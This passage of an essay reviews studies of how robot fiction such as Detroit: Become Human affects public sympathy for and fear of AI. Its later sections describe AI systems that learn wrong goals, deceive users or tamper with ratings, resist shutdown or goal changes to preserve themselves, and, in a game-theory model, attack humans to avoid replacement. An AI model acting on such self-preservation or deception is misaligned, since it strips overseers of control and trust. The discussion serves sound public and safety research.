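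But this path is larger than the total difference between the groups, which was 0.16, so everything else in the model combined must have lowered willingness by about 0.14. Appel and colleagues sensibly suggest that understanding a technology better can also make people like it less. For example, one viewer might see a patient helper for a lonely father, while another might see a family handing their father over to a machine.

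None of the film experiment's questions concerned the robot's own interests, so it is closest to the Irish students' answers on android childcare. It suggests a similar reading of those answers, that a story showing a machine doing a job can make the job easier to imagine. It is less clear whether such a story also makes people want the machine.

### The robots people remember

Surveys can cover a lifetime of films, but they can't establish cause and effect. In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 older adults (average age 66) to list up to three films they remembered that featured a robot. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious about robots in general.

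According to Penn State, where the researchers worked, people who remembered robots that were humanlike or that they felt sorry for were less anxious about robots. Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* reports that remembering even killers like the Terminator was associated with less anxiety. If that is right, a film doesn't need a sympathetic robot to make robots seem less alarming, and familiarity alone may be enough.

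The effect could also run the other way, because people who are comfortable with technology probably watch more films about robots and remember them better. The count measures memory at least as much as viewing, and in this sample it ranged only from one to three.

In an online survey, 410 American adults of all ages named every robot character they could think of and then watched a video of a real humanoid robot. This time, the number of characters people named was unrelated to what they thought of the real robot. But those who remembered good and sympathetic robots were slightly more inclined to think that it could have feelings, to trust it and to accept an invitation to work with it. This is one of the few signs that sympathy for fictional machines goes along with *mind perception* of real ones, meaning the judgement that they can think, plan, sense or feel. However, some people may simply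 think well of all robots, fictional or real.

In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were also more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to a computer. This held after allowing for age, income, politics and overall television viewing. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing went with about 0.3 points more support on a scale from 0 to 4.

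Uploading a mind would create much the same kind of being as the emulation in Ladak and colleagues' story. Screen fiction often portrays this grimly. In an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, for example, a man imprisons uploaded minds as servants. Regular viewers were still more in favour of the technology, so either the warnings don't put them off or enthusiasts watch regardless. The survey had no question about whether an uploaded mind would have rights, which is the issue such episodes raise most sharply.

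### Do frightening robots frighten people?

The opposite concern is that science fiction makes people too afraid of AI. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting memories of *The Terminator*. Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this accusation in a survey experiment and describe the results in Good Authority.

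Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. They varied the wording, so that some people read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". They also varied the order, so that half answered the questions about films first, which put films like *The Terminator* in their minds before they gave an opinion on weapons.

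Neither made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey. People opposed the weapons, and their support for a ban campaign was no different when the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". When asked to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Because the order of the questions was random, this second result is slightly stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that reminding enthusiasts of the films strengthened their opposition. But it applies only to the most devoted viewers, and researchers who find no overall effect and then look at smaller groups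 will sometimes find one by chance.

A reminder also exposes people to very little fiction. Ticking *The Terminator* on a list takes a second, and most Americans have known for decades what a killer robot is. The experiment shows that a label and a list of titles don't change people's opinions, but it can't measure the effect of decades of such films, because nobody can assign people to grow up without them.

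Someone can oppose a weapon without fearing that AI will escape human control. They might instead distrust the generals who would use it. The older adults who remembered *The Terminator* with less anxiety were thinking about robots in general, so their answers don't contradict those of the science fiction enthusiasts, because a person can welcome a robot that helps with the shopping and still want to outlaw one that carries a gun.

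Interviews give a better idea of the lasting effects of frightening films. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen.

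Students described bad futures easily and vividly, usually by drawing on a film. About a third used a film's title as shorthand, and one answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so its images evidently reach people who don't seek it out. The students' descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare or safer streets, and mentioned hardly any films.

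Although the students could easily imagine what the films showed, they mostly didn't take them as forecasts. They thought milder versions of the problems might turn out to be real. One student mentioned films in which a human and an AI become emotionally attached, a story she knew well, but she couldn't imagine a robot ever having that effect on her.

Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the two kinds of future an "imagination gap". *Detroit* might narrow it a little, since it can end with androids winning a place of their own. A player who has seen that ending has at least one detailed picture of humans and machines settling their differences. Judging by the interviews, the player could use that picture to think and talk about the future but might still consider such an outcome unlikely.

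### Does it matter that the robot isn't real?

Most of these stories are at a disadvantage because everyone knows the robot is invented. Naneva tested how much this matters by showing people identical robots and varying only whether they believed the robots were fictional. People who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes toward both those robots and robots in general. Their implicit attitudes, which researchers try to measure with timed sorting tasks, were no different.

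The robots were the same, so the difference must come from whether people believed they were real or fictional. A robot that people think is fictional may remind them of other fictional robots, many of which kill people. Or people may be more impressed by a robot they think somebody has built.

This is discouraging for *Detroit*, because Kara might win more goodwill for machines if players thought she existed. It fits the worry that players can dismiss her feelings as scripted, and the low believability ratings people gave the emulation's story. Fictional robots may still have some influence, however. In Naneva's comparison, both sets of robots might have improved attitudes compared with seeing no robot, with the "real" ones improving them more.

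The finding also suggests an experiment that nobody seems to have used to study moral concern. Researchers could give two groups the same account of an AI system pleading not to be switched off, telling one group that it came from a company's records and the other that it came from a game, and explain the deception afterwards. If the first group thought the AI's interests mattered more, fiction would be a weak way of changing minds about real AI. If the groups agreed, the fact that Kara is fictional would be less of an obstacle than it seems.

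### Looking out through a robot's eyes

While a player sees Kara on a screen, usually from behind, Ventre-Dominey, Gibert and colleagues (2019), in *Embodiment into a robot increases its acceptability*, gave people the physical sensation of being a real robot in a laboratory.

Participants wore a headset showing the view from cameras in a robot's eyes. A sensor tracked their head movements, and the robot turned its head to match, with a delay too short to notice. The researchers then put a mirror in front of the robot, so participants saw a robot's face in place of their own, moving exactly as they did.

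Each person tried two robots: iCub, which has a humanoid body the size of a three-year-old's, and Reeti, which looks like a cartoon character. One robot followed the person's head movements. The other stayed still in the first experiment and moved independently of the person in the second. Each experiment had 16 participants, and nobody took part in both.

In both, participants felt much closer to the robot that followed them, choosing circles that overlapped more on the same kind of scale that Ladak and colleagues used. They also liked it more. It made no difference which robot it was, so a human body wasn't necessary, although both robots had a face with eyes, a nose and a mouth.

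The results differ slightly from the paper's title, which says that embodiment *increases* acceptability. The researchers measured liking before and after, and the significant changes they report are drops, for the robot that stayed still and the one that moved independently. Liking for the robot that followed participants appears to have risen, but they report no separate test of that rise. Much of the gap may therefore come from people liking a robot less after it ignored them. The researchers had encouraged them to keep moving their heads to get it to respond, and it never did.

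Feeling close to the robot also didn't lead people to think it was like them. Participants answered 15 questions about their own habits and opinions, such as whether they arrive at meetings on time, and later guessed how the robot would answer. Their guesses didn't correlate with their own answers, even for the robot that moved with them.

A follow-up, *Insights on embodiment induced by visuo-tactile stimulation during robotic telepresence* (Farizon, Dominey and Ventre-Dominey, 2021), helps show which part of the experience matters. It kept the headset, the mirror and the two robots but removed participants' control of the robot. The 24 participants looked at the robot's reflection without moving. One experimenter stroked the participant's cheek with a paintbrush while another stroked the robot's, either at the same moment or about a second apart.

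When the strokes matched, people felt more strongly that the robot's face was theirs and that they were where the robot was. They also felt more able to control it, though they weren't controlling anything. But they didn't like the robot more or feel closer to it than when the strokes were out of step. Farizon and colleagues conclude that feeling embodied in a robot isn't enough to make people like it or feel close to it. They think people have to move it deliberately.

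Frustration could explain part of the contrast between the two studies. People felt the least liking for the robot whose head moved independently, perhaps because it annoyed them, while people waiting for a brush had no reason to be annoyed with the robot. But frustration can't explain why people felt closer to the robot that copied their head movements than to either robot in the paintbrush study. The conclusion about deliberate movement is promising but not yet secure, because the comparison is between separate groups of volunteers and 24 people are too few to rule out a small benefit from the brush.

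### What interaction adds to watching

Controlling a machine seems to add something that watching and imagining don't, most likely a sense of closeness to that particular machine. Meeting a robot in person may also do more than seeing it on a screen. In an experiment with a social robot, direct contact affected both explicit and implicit attitudes, while watching a video made by a friend who had met the robot affected only implicit ones.

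There is much less reason to think that interaction increases moral consideration. The people who steered iCub and Reeti rated how likeable and close the robots seemed, but were not asked whether a robot could be wronged. Ladak and colleagues did ask about moral concern and found that it stayed the same when closeness differed. In the poverty game, people who only watched changed their attitudes more than those who played, so it also gives no reason to assume that control makes people more sympathetic to a group.

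In these experiments, people came to feel closer to a robot that did exactly what they did, and less close to one that moved independently. In *Detroit*, the android Kara stops obeying Todd, but she still follows the player's instructions. Some of the closeness players feel towards her might be what people feel for any machine that responds perfectly, and someone can feel a lot of it while still wanting AI to do as it is told.

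## Do people who sympathise with AI fear it less?

Playing as Kara might make someone fonder of androids without making them less worried about AI. People pity a beaten dog and still keep their hands away from its mouth. A game that raises sympathy should lower fear if the two are opposites, but otherwise it could leave fear unchanged or raise it too.

The studies of players provide little evidence on this question. Answers to *Detroit*'s in-game questionnaire showed both acceptance of androids and worry about technology, and the Irish students' answers about the threat from technology didn't change significantly. Researchers have asked the general public about both sympathy and fear in much more detail.

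### Concern and worry in the same survey

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey has covered both sympathy for AI and fear of it since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, with 1,232 American adults. Of those with an opinion, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% thought they belonged in the "moral circle", the group of beings whose treatment matters morally. In the same wave, according to Anthis and colleagues, 69% thought AI might harm people in the United States. If the same people had opinions on both questions, at least 44% of them thought both that sentient AIs deserve respect and that AI might do harm.

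So people can both sympathise with AI and fear it, but sympathetic people could still be less fearful than everyone else. In 2021, there was little sign of this. Support for banning sentient AI and related technologies, which the researchers call caution, was not correlated with moral consideration of sentient AIs. However, cautious people tended to expect the welfare of sentient AIs to matter less as a social issue in the future.

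Two years later, a survey with a larger set of questions found a different result. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports two clusters of attitudes among 1,099 American adults. The first combined seeing AI as a threat, expecting it to endanger humanity's existence and supporting bans. The second combined concern for how AIs are treated, attributing minds to chatbots' underlying language models, trusting AIs and feeling positive about them. People who scored higher on one cluster tended to score lower on the other, so in this survey those who cared more about AIs feared them less on average.

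That could be because sympathy reduces fear or because fear reduces sympathy. But the second cluster also includes trust and excitement, so part of the explanation may be that some people like new technology and others don't. An enthusiast might express concern for robots' welfare and optimism about safety without either view influencing the other.

Some results don't fit a simple trade-off. Wanting AI to be subservient to humans was not clearly related to either cluster. People who thought reality matches science fiction saw slightly more risk from AI than others, but also trusted AIs more and felt more positive about them.

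In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) asked 283 Americans how much respect, compassion, fear, disgust and other emotions they felt towards robots and AI, and whether considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings. They then estimated how well each attitude predicted the answers on fairness, allowing for the other attitudes and for characteristics such as age and politics. Positive emotions had a coefficient of 0.29, where 0 would mean no link. Negative emotions had a coefficient of only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The coefficient was 0.06 for perceived threats to people's jobs and safety, and 0.01 for perceived threats to human identity.

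In this sample, warmth was associated with more moral consideration, but fear was associated with only slightly less. The researchers were surprised that threats mattered so little. One possible reason is that their analysis also controlled for prejudice against machines. If fear makes people prejudiced and prejudice makes them withhold concern, controlling for prejudice would hide much of fear's influence. The questions about threats were also partly about job losses, and someone can blame robots for unemployment without expecting them to escape human control.

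### More worry, less respect

American opinion since 2021 looks more like a trade-off between sympathy for AI and fear of it. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared the survey's first two waves and found that Americans felt significantly more threatened by AI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, than in 2021. Support for protecting sentient AIs fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Concern for one type of machine, companion robots that look like animals, rose significantly. The researchers speculated that attention to AI's risks might be reducing moral consideration for AIs.

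Later waves make this more plausible, since respect for sentient AIs had fallen by 2026 while worry about AI had grown. But two national averages can move in opposite directions without either causing the other. Millions of people began using chatbots in those years, and daily use could make AI seem both more powerful and less like a person.

Pauketat and colleagues found that support for a ban on developing sentient AI also rose, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. This support isn't a clear measure of fear, because someone might want a ban to prevent sentient machines from being hurt by people, as well as to keep people safe.

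Support for bans also depends heavily on the question. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked about AI with "subjective experience", meaning AI that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban such systems, and 41% disagreed. Most (85%) wanted developers to start introducing safeguards against harm, but the question didn't specify whether the safeguards would protect humans or AIs.

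In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally towards people.

If most people think machines that can feel are more dangerous, a game that persuades its players that machines could feel might also make them more afraid of machines. But a machine that feels pain would presumably want the pain to stop, and people may also be assuming that it could act to stop it. To find out whether the feeling or the ability to act worries them, researchers would have to describe a machine that feels but can't act on its own.

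### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran experiments that separate *autonomy*, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience. They chose these two because stories about AI usually combine them. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, has both, and so does Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*.

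Psychologists who study mind perception make a similar distinction. People tend to judge minds by *agency*, which covers planning and self-control, and by *experience*, which covers feelings and sensations. Some studies divide agency further, into thinking and planning. People associate agency with responsibility for one's actions, and experience with the capacity to be wronged. When the Edge Hill students blamed the android in the drowning dilemma, they were judging its agency.

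The researchers first ran three pilot studies, with 374 people in total, to see whether the public understands "autonomy" and "sentience" as scholars do. In the first, 124 people defined the terms in their own words. They connected autonomy with independence, freedom and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Emotions, pain and pleasure appeared under sentience, and making one's own choices under autonomy, but free will appeared under both. The third pilot, with 150 people, tested the descriptions for the main experiments.

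In those experiments, 2,702 American adults read about a hypothetical assistant called Corion that does calculations and searches for information. Some read that Corion was autonomous. For example, when a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, abandoned its calculations and read about wind. Others read that Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the same breeze. Comparison groups read either that it couldn't turn itself on or that it couldn't feel anything. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

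The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256) only sentience. In the third (741) and fourth (1,451), Corion could be autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth also left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels had influenced people.

Participants rated Corion's mind. They also answered questions about whether AIs in general deserve respect and fair treatment, whether AIs may harm people, and whether the world should ban certain advanced technologies, such as sentient AI. The table gives effect sizes for three of these measures. Those for the last two experiments are calculated from the published test statistics.

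| Measure | Description of Corion | First or second experiment | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs deserve good treatment | Autonomous | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | Sentient | 0.24 (p = 0.054) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| AIs may harm people | Autonomous | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| | Sentient | 0.32 | not significant | not significant |
| Support for bans | Autonomous | not significant | not significant | not significant |
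| | Sentient | 0.30 | −0.15 | not significant |

Both descriptions made people more considerate towards AIs in general, even though they had read about only one fictional assistant. Neither description made AIs seem significantly less harmful in any of the experiments. This is the best evidence that coming to care more about AI doesn't automatically make people fear it less.

The paper concludes that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does, and that autonomy increases perceived threat more. The individual results are less consistent. When the researchers tested the two descriptions separately, autonomy had the larger effect on moral consideration. The third experiment showed the clearest difference, but in the fourth, sentience had only a slightly larger effect than autonomy.

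The conclusion about threat is also tentative. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, but in the largest one its effect was only 0.11 and barely significant (p = 0.043). The effect of sentience in that experiment was not significant, but as with the Irish students, this doesn't show that the two effects differ.

Pauketat and colleagues also combined all 42 effects from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, sentience had a larger effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). These averages are much larger than the numbers in the table because they include judgements about Corion itself. People who had just read that Corion was autonomous naturally rated it as more autonomous, with an effect size of 3.2. The averages are therefore a poor measure of how far sentience or autonomy changes sympathy or fear.

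### Filling in what the story leaves out

Sentience made AI seem more harmful in the second experiment, but not in the third or fourth. The most likely reason is that participants guessed at what the descriptions left out. When a description said only that Corion could feel, they also rated it as much more autonomous (an effect size of 1.64). When it said only that Corion was autonomous, they also rated it as much more sentient (1.30). The later experiments stated both qualities outright, so participants had less to guess, and by the fourth experiment these effects had shrunk to about 0.4 and 0.2.

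Sentience may therefore seem threatening mainly when people assume that a machine with feelings will also act on its own. Further analysis of the fourth experiment gave this some support, though the researchers call it exploratory. They also note that ChatGPT was released between the second and third experiments, so people in the later experiments may have had a different kind of AI in mind. If assumptions about autonomy explain the fear, most of the 59% who told Dreksler and colleagues that having feelings makes AI more dangerous might answer differently about a machine that couldn't act on its own.

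Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the largest. Autonomy never had a significant effect, although people who saw AI as more harmful were generally more in favour of bans. Reading about one unusual assistant may be too little to change people's views on international policy.

All the participants came from Prolific. American Prolific users felt less threatened by AI than a representative sample in the 2024 AIMS wave, scoring 4.47 against 4.72 on a scale from 1 to 7. The effects might differ among people who start out more worried.

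### From Corion to Kara

*Detroit* presents feeling and independence together, which the Corion experiments deliberately avoided. When Kara breaks through the wall, she stops obeying and, at the same moment, shows that she is frightened for Alice. The other androids who become deviant go through much the same change.

The closest comparison is between people who read that Corion had neither quality and people who read that it had both. In the third experiment, the second group thought AIs deserved better treatment and were more likely to do harm. In the fourth, the second group again showed more moral consideration for AIs, but the difference in perceived harm was not significant. By analogy, *Detroit* might raise sympathy for AI and, to a lesser extent, fear of it. This is an inference, because nobody has tested it on players.

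*Nier: Automata* reveals the two qualities in a different order, showing its machines' independence long before their inner life. This resembles adding sentience to an autonomous Corion. In the third experiment, people who read about both qualities gave AI more moral consideration than those who read only about autonomy, but they didn't see it as significantly more harmful. *Nier* might therefore raise sympathy without adding to fear. The rise in sympathy is doubtful, though, because in the fourth experiment adding sentience to autonomy didn't significantly increase moral consideration. Either quality alone produced most of the increase that the two produced together.

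Both comparisons extrapolate a long way from a short description. Corion's boldest act is to read about the weather, whereas Markus can lead an armed revolt. If Corion's reading makes AI seem slightly more dangerous, a revolt might make it seem much more so. On the other hand, Corion's decisions are unexplained, while the player of *Detroit* knows why Markus is fighting and has often chosen what he does. An autonomous machine may be less frightening when the person judging it understands its reasons and is playing as it.

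### The advantages of a good android

Kara has feelings and a will of her own, but she is also kind, looks human and notices when a child is scared. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) measured how much such qualities matter, using a *conjoint experiment*. They showed people pairs of AIs with randomly varied features and asked which one it would be more morally wrong to harm.

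Each of the 1,163 American participants made 13 such choices, so they judged 30,238 descriptions in all. One AI might be very cooperative, somewhat emotional and without a body, while the other might be uncooperative but look human. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed an AI's chance of being chosen, averaged over its other features.

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
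|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Has a robot-like body | 6.6 |

Most rows compare an AI that has the feature "to a great extent" with one that doesn't have it at all. The two rows on bodies compare each kind of body with no body. Using intelligence "to a great extent" instead of "somewhat" added 8.4 points.

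Four of the five most important features are *prosocial*, meaning that they help an AI treat people well. The fifth is a human-like body. The researchers had expected every feature to matter, but earlier research on moral consideration had focused on whether a being can have experiences. They think prosocial features matter so much because people see AI as a threat to their jobs, identity or even survival, and so grant it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well.

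The experiment didn't measure fear, so it can't confirm this explanation. A simpler explanation is that people prefer to protect anyone who is kind. Participants also had to choose one AI from each pair, even if they thought neither could be wronged, so the results show which AIs people would put first but not how much consideration they would give any of them.

Kara has nearly all the features at the top of the table, so she is very well suited to making players think it wrong to harm an android. Breaking through the wall makes her better suited still. She becomes less cooperative with Todd, but she gains autonomy, shows emotion and acts on a moral judgement, and moral judgement counted for more than cooperation in the experiment.

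This affects which other AIs players are likely to sympathise with. Chatbots use human language and can recognise and express emotions, at least in the behavioural sense the experiment used, but they don't have Kara's face or body. Someone moved by Kara might extend some of that concern to a kind and expressive chatbot, but very little to software that approves loans.

An AI made for entertainment was also 11.5 points less likely to be chosen than one made for companionship. This result is awkward for games, because Kara is a carer in the story but entertainment for players. Anthis and colleagues found that, of the 11 types of AI in the AIMS survey, people had the least moral concern for video game characters. The survey didn't cover heroines like Kara specifically, and most game characters are much easier to ignore. Still, people evidently don't start out with much concern for the machines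 they meet in games.

A likeable hero could also lower fear in a way that the Corion experiments couldn't detect. Corion has no particular attitude to humans, so a reader who learns that it acts on its own still doesn't know what it might do. Kara's player knows that she wants Alice to be safe, because the story keeps showing it. If people fear autonomous machines mainly because they can't tell what the machines intend, getting to know a well-meaning one might reassure them. They would then be less worried because Kara is good, rather than because they believe she can feel.

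Players who choose Markus's armed revolt might react differently, because they see an android who has feelings and a just cause but uses force against humans. Researchers could randomly assign players to the violent or the peaceful route, then ask both groups about AI's welfare and its dangers. If both groups were equally concerned about androids' welfare but those who played the violent route were more afraid of AI, it would suggest that fear depends less on sympathy for an android than on what players have seen it do.

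## Do stories of machine personhood distract from AI danger or help people take it seriously?

*Detroit*'s androids can be gentle or violent depending on the player's choices, but when they turn on people, they nearly always have a grievance. Critics of such stories suspect that this gives players the wrong idea of what makes a machine dangerous, or gets them thinking about rights when they should be thinking about safety. Either would be *crowding out*, in which one way of seeing AI takes attention or belief away from another. Others argue that concern for machines and concern about the danger they pose can support each other, because people who take a machine's interests seriously are less likely to fight it. Some scholars think that stories like *Detroit* have little to do with AI, because the androids stand for people.

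Nobody has tested these views on players, so the dispute is mostly about whose reasoning is more convincing.

### Dangerous for the wrong reasons

In *Detroit*'s opening mission, an android named Daniel has killed a girl's father and taken her hostage. Manderson's *Meaning in Constructed Reality* describes how the player, investigating as Connor, can find out why. Daniel was close to the family and had just learned that they were going to replace him. The androids Kara and Markus have grievances too. Each of the three obeys until it "wakes up", and if it then becomes violent, humans have given it a reason.

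Researchers who worry about losing control of AI are usually concerned with something other than machine personhood. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned that training tends to reward what people can measure, which may not be what they want. He also warned that training could produce systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well.

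A system like that needs no feelings or grievance. If a company trains an assistant by rewarding answers that customers rate highly, it might get one that tries to help people or one that tries to get high ratings. The two could behave the same way for a long time. If the second became capable enough, it might deceive customers or tamper with the ratings. Treating it kindly wouldn't help, because nobody had mistreated it.

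A *Detroit* player could come away believing that software is safe as long as it shows no sign of becoming conscious, and that a machine has no reason to harm people who treat it well. Neither belief holds for a system that has learned the wrong goal. This seems to be the strongest form of the crowding-out argument, because even players who became more worried about AI could still be watching for the wrong signs.

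Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, objects to starting any discussion of advanced AI from films or novels, even when everyone knows they are fiction. He grants that few people take films for prophecies, and notes that fans of *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when someone suggests building a very smart AI, he says, people reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it had really happened. The Budapest students did something similar when they used *The Matrix* as shorthand for a bad future without expecting it to come true.

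Yudkowsky argues that so many futures are possible that nearly all the work of predicting lies in finding the few that deserve discussion. He counts evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. Picking out one future among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the possibilities to four. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that work. The figures are only illustrative, but the same objection applies to asking whether androids will demand their freedom. That question assumes machines with feelings, humanlike wishes and a common cause, and the androids in *Detroit* have all three.

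Yudkowsky also thinks that films turn the subject into a contest between "Us" and "Them", so that people ask who will win and who should win. They forget that AIs could have a huge variety of minds, and that the outcome may depend on how people design an AI at the start. *Detroit* fits this description well. CyberLife, the company that makes the androids, has already designed them by the time the player takes over, and the player is left to decide which side should prevail.

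But most of Yudkowsky's examples are films about hostile machines. If fiction distorts people's thinking, stories about dangerous AI distort it too, and his essay gives no reason to prefer *The Terminator* to *Detroit*. His evidence comes largely from his own conversations. He also relied on research suggesting that a glimpse of a single word can sway people's judgement, but other laboratories later repeated several well-known experiments of that kind and did not get the same results. The survey on autonomous weapons is another reason for doubt, since a reminder of science fiction films left most people's opinions unchanged.

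The best reply to the crowding-out argument is that a flawed picture of danger may be a better starting point than none. Many people think of AI as a tool that does what its user wants, so they have no reason to worry about its goals. *Detroit* at least gets players used to machines that have their own goals. Correcting "it might resent us" to "it might have learned the wrong goal" could be easier than persuading someone that software can have goals at all. But players may never make that correction, since nothing in the game prompts them to.

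### Reluctance to switch a machine off

Sympathy could interfere with safety more directly if it made people unwilling to shut down a system they believed could suffer. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about AI's dangers, and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino made this argument in *Illusions of AI consciousness* (*Science*, 2025). The philosopher Bradford Saad quotes it at length in a reply, *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*.

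Bengio and Elmoznino think that much of the public, and many scientists, may come to believe that AI systems are conscious. Some people might then give AIs the goal of preserving themselves, which all living things share. A sufficiently intelligent system with that goal would foresee that humans might turn it off, which would give it a reason to control or get rid of them. People might also give AIs a legal right to survive, which could make it harder to shut down a class of systems that later turned out to be dangerous. Bengio and Elmoznino compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is hard even though nobody thinks the bombs have a right to exist.

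Suleyman (2025), Microsoft's head of AI, has a similar fear. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* warns of "seemingly conscious AI", which would imitate consciousness perfectly without being conscious. He thinks developers could build it within a few years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, goals of its own and claims about its experiences, and that some people would then campaign for its right not to be switched off. In a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Suleyman says that AI must not "trigger human empathy circuits" by claiming to suffer or to want a life of its own.

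Chloe, the android on *Detroit*'s main menu, asks the player to set her free, which is almost exactly the behavior Suleyman wants companies to avoid. If a real assistant made the same request, players who had freed Chloe might find it a little harder to refuse. But they gave up very little by freeing her, and hardly any of them can have thought she was conscious. Their choice is poor evidence of what they would do about a real system that was endangering people.

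For *Detroit* to cause the problem that Bengio and Elmoznino describe, it would have to convince players that real machines could feel. Players would then have to support a machine's right to survive because of that belief, and keep supporting it even when a system was dangerous. The evidence for the first step is weak. The Irish students became slightly more open to machine consciousness whichever of Kara's chapters they played, but there was no comparison group that played something else. No study of players has tested the other two steps.

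People also don't treat a right to life as unlimited. Saad points out that we accept killing in self-defence and restrict the freedom of people who carry dangerous infections, as long as the response is proportionate to the threat. Killing someone is wrong if the threat is minor or there is a gentler way to stop them. By the same standard, people could shut down a seriously dangerous AI even if it had moral status, though they would need a better reason than convenience. Saad adds that powerful AIs with moral status would be harder to manage safely because there would be less margin for error. Saad considers this another reason not to build them.

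Saad agrees that a right to survival could complicate safety work, but thinks that a system could develop a dangerous drive to preserve itself for many reasons unrelated to seeming conscious. Stopping AIs from seeming conscious would therefore leave most of the danger in place. Refusing them any protection is also risky, because a system whose goals conflict with ours would then have less reason to cooperate, and if it were conscious, people might be treating it terribly.

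Suleyman's essay is less useful to people who think that talk of AI rights distracts from the danger of a takeover, because he doesn't take that danger very seriously. He says that our "sci-fi inspired imaginations" make us fear that AI could become deceptive without anyone designing it to. Experiments cited in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) are evidence against him, because existing models deceived people and resisted attempts to change their goals.

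Press coverage of Suleyman's essay includes an example of one concern about AI replacing another. Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about 'AI psychosis'*, begins by telling readers to forget doomsday scenarios in which AI overthrows humanity, because Suleyman's real worry is AI that seems too alive. This may just be a lively way to open an article, and there is no sign that it led readers to dismiss those scenarios.

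Bengio and Elmoznino want developers, at least for now, to build AI that seems and works more like a tool and less like a conscious agent. Saad enthusiastically supports this because tools are also less likely to be beings that people could mistreat. Saad also sees a chance for people who worry about AI safety and people who worry about AI welfare to work together. A *Detroit* player could join them if sympathy leads the player to think that CyberLife should never have made androids that could suffer, which is much the same policy.

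### Peace through trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, go further and argue that giving AIs certain legal rights would make humans safer. Their argument applies to any AI that can plan strategically, has some power in the world and has goals that differ at least somewhat from ours. It doesn't depend on the AI being conscious or on anyone feeling sorry for it.

At present, such a system would be the property of the company that owned it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by, say, 40%, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. The AI would want to prevent this, since it can't achieve anything once switched off. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone, and they use invented numbers to represent how much each side gets of what it wants.

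| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Whatever the humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if the humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans don't. The same goes for the humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

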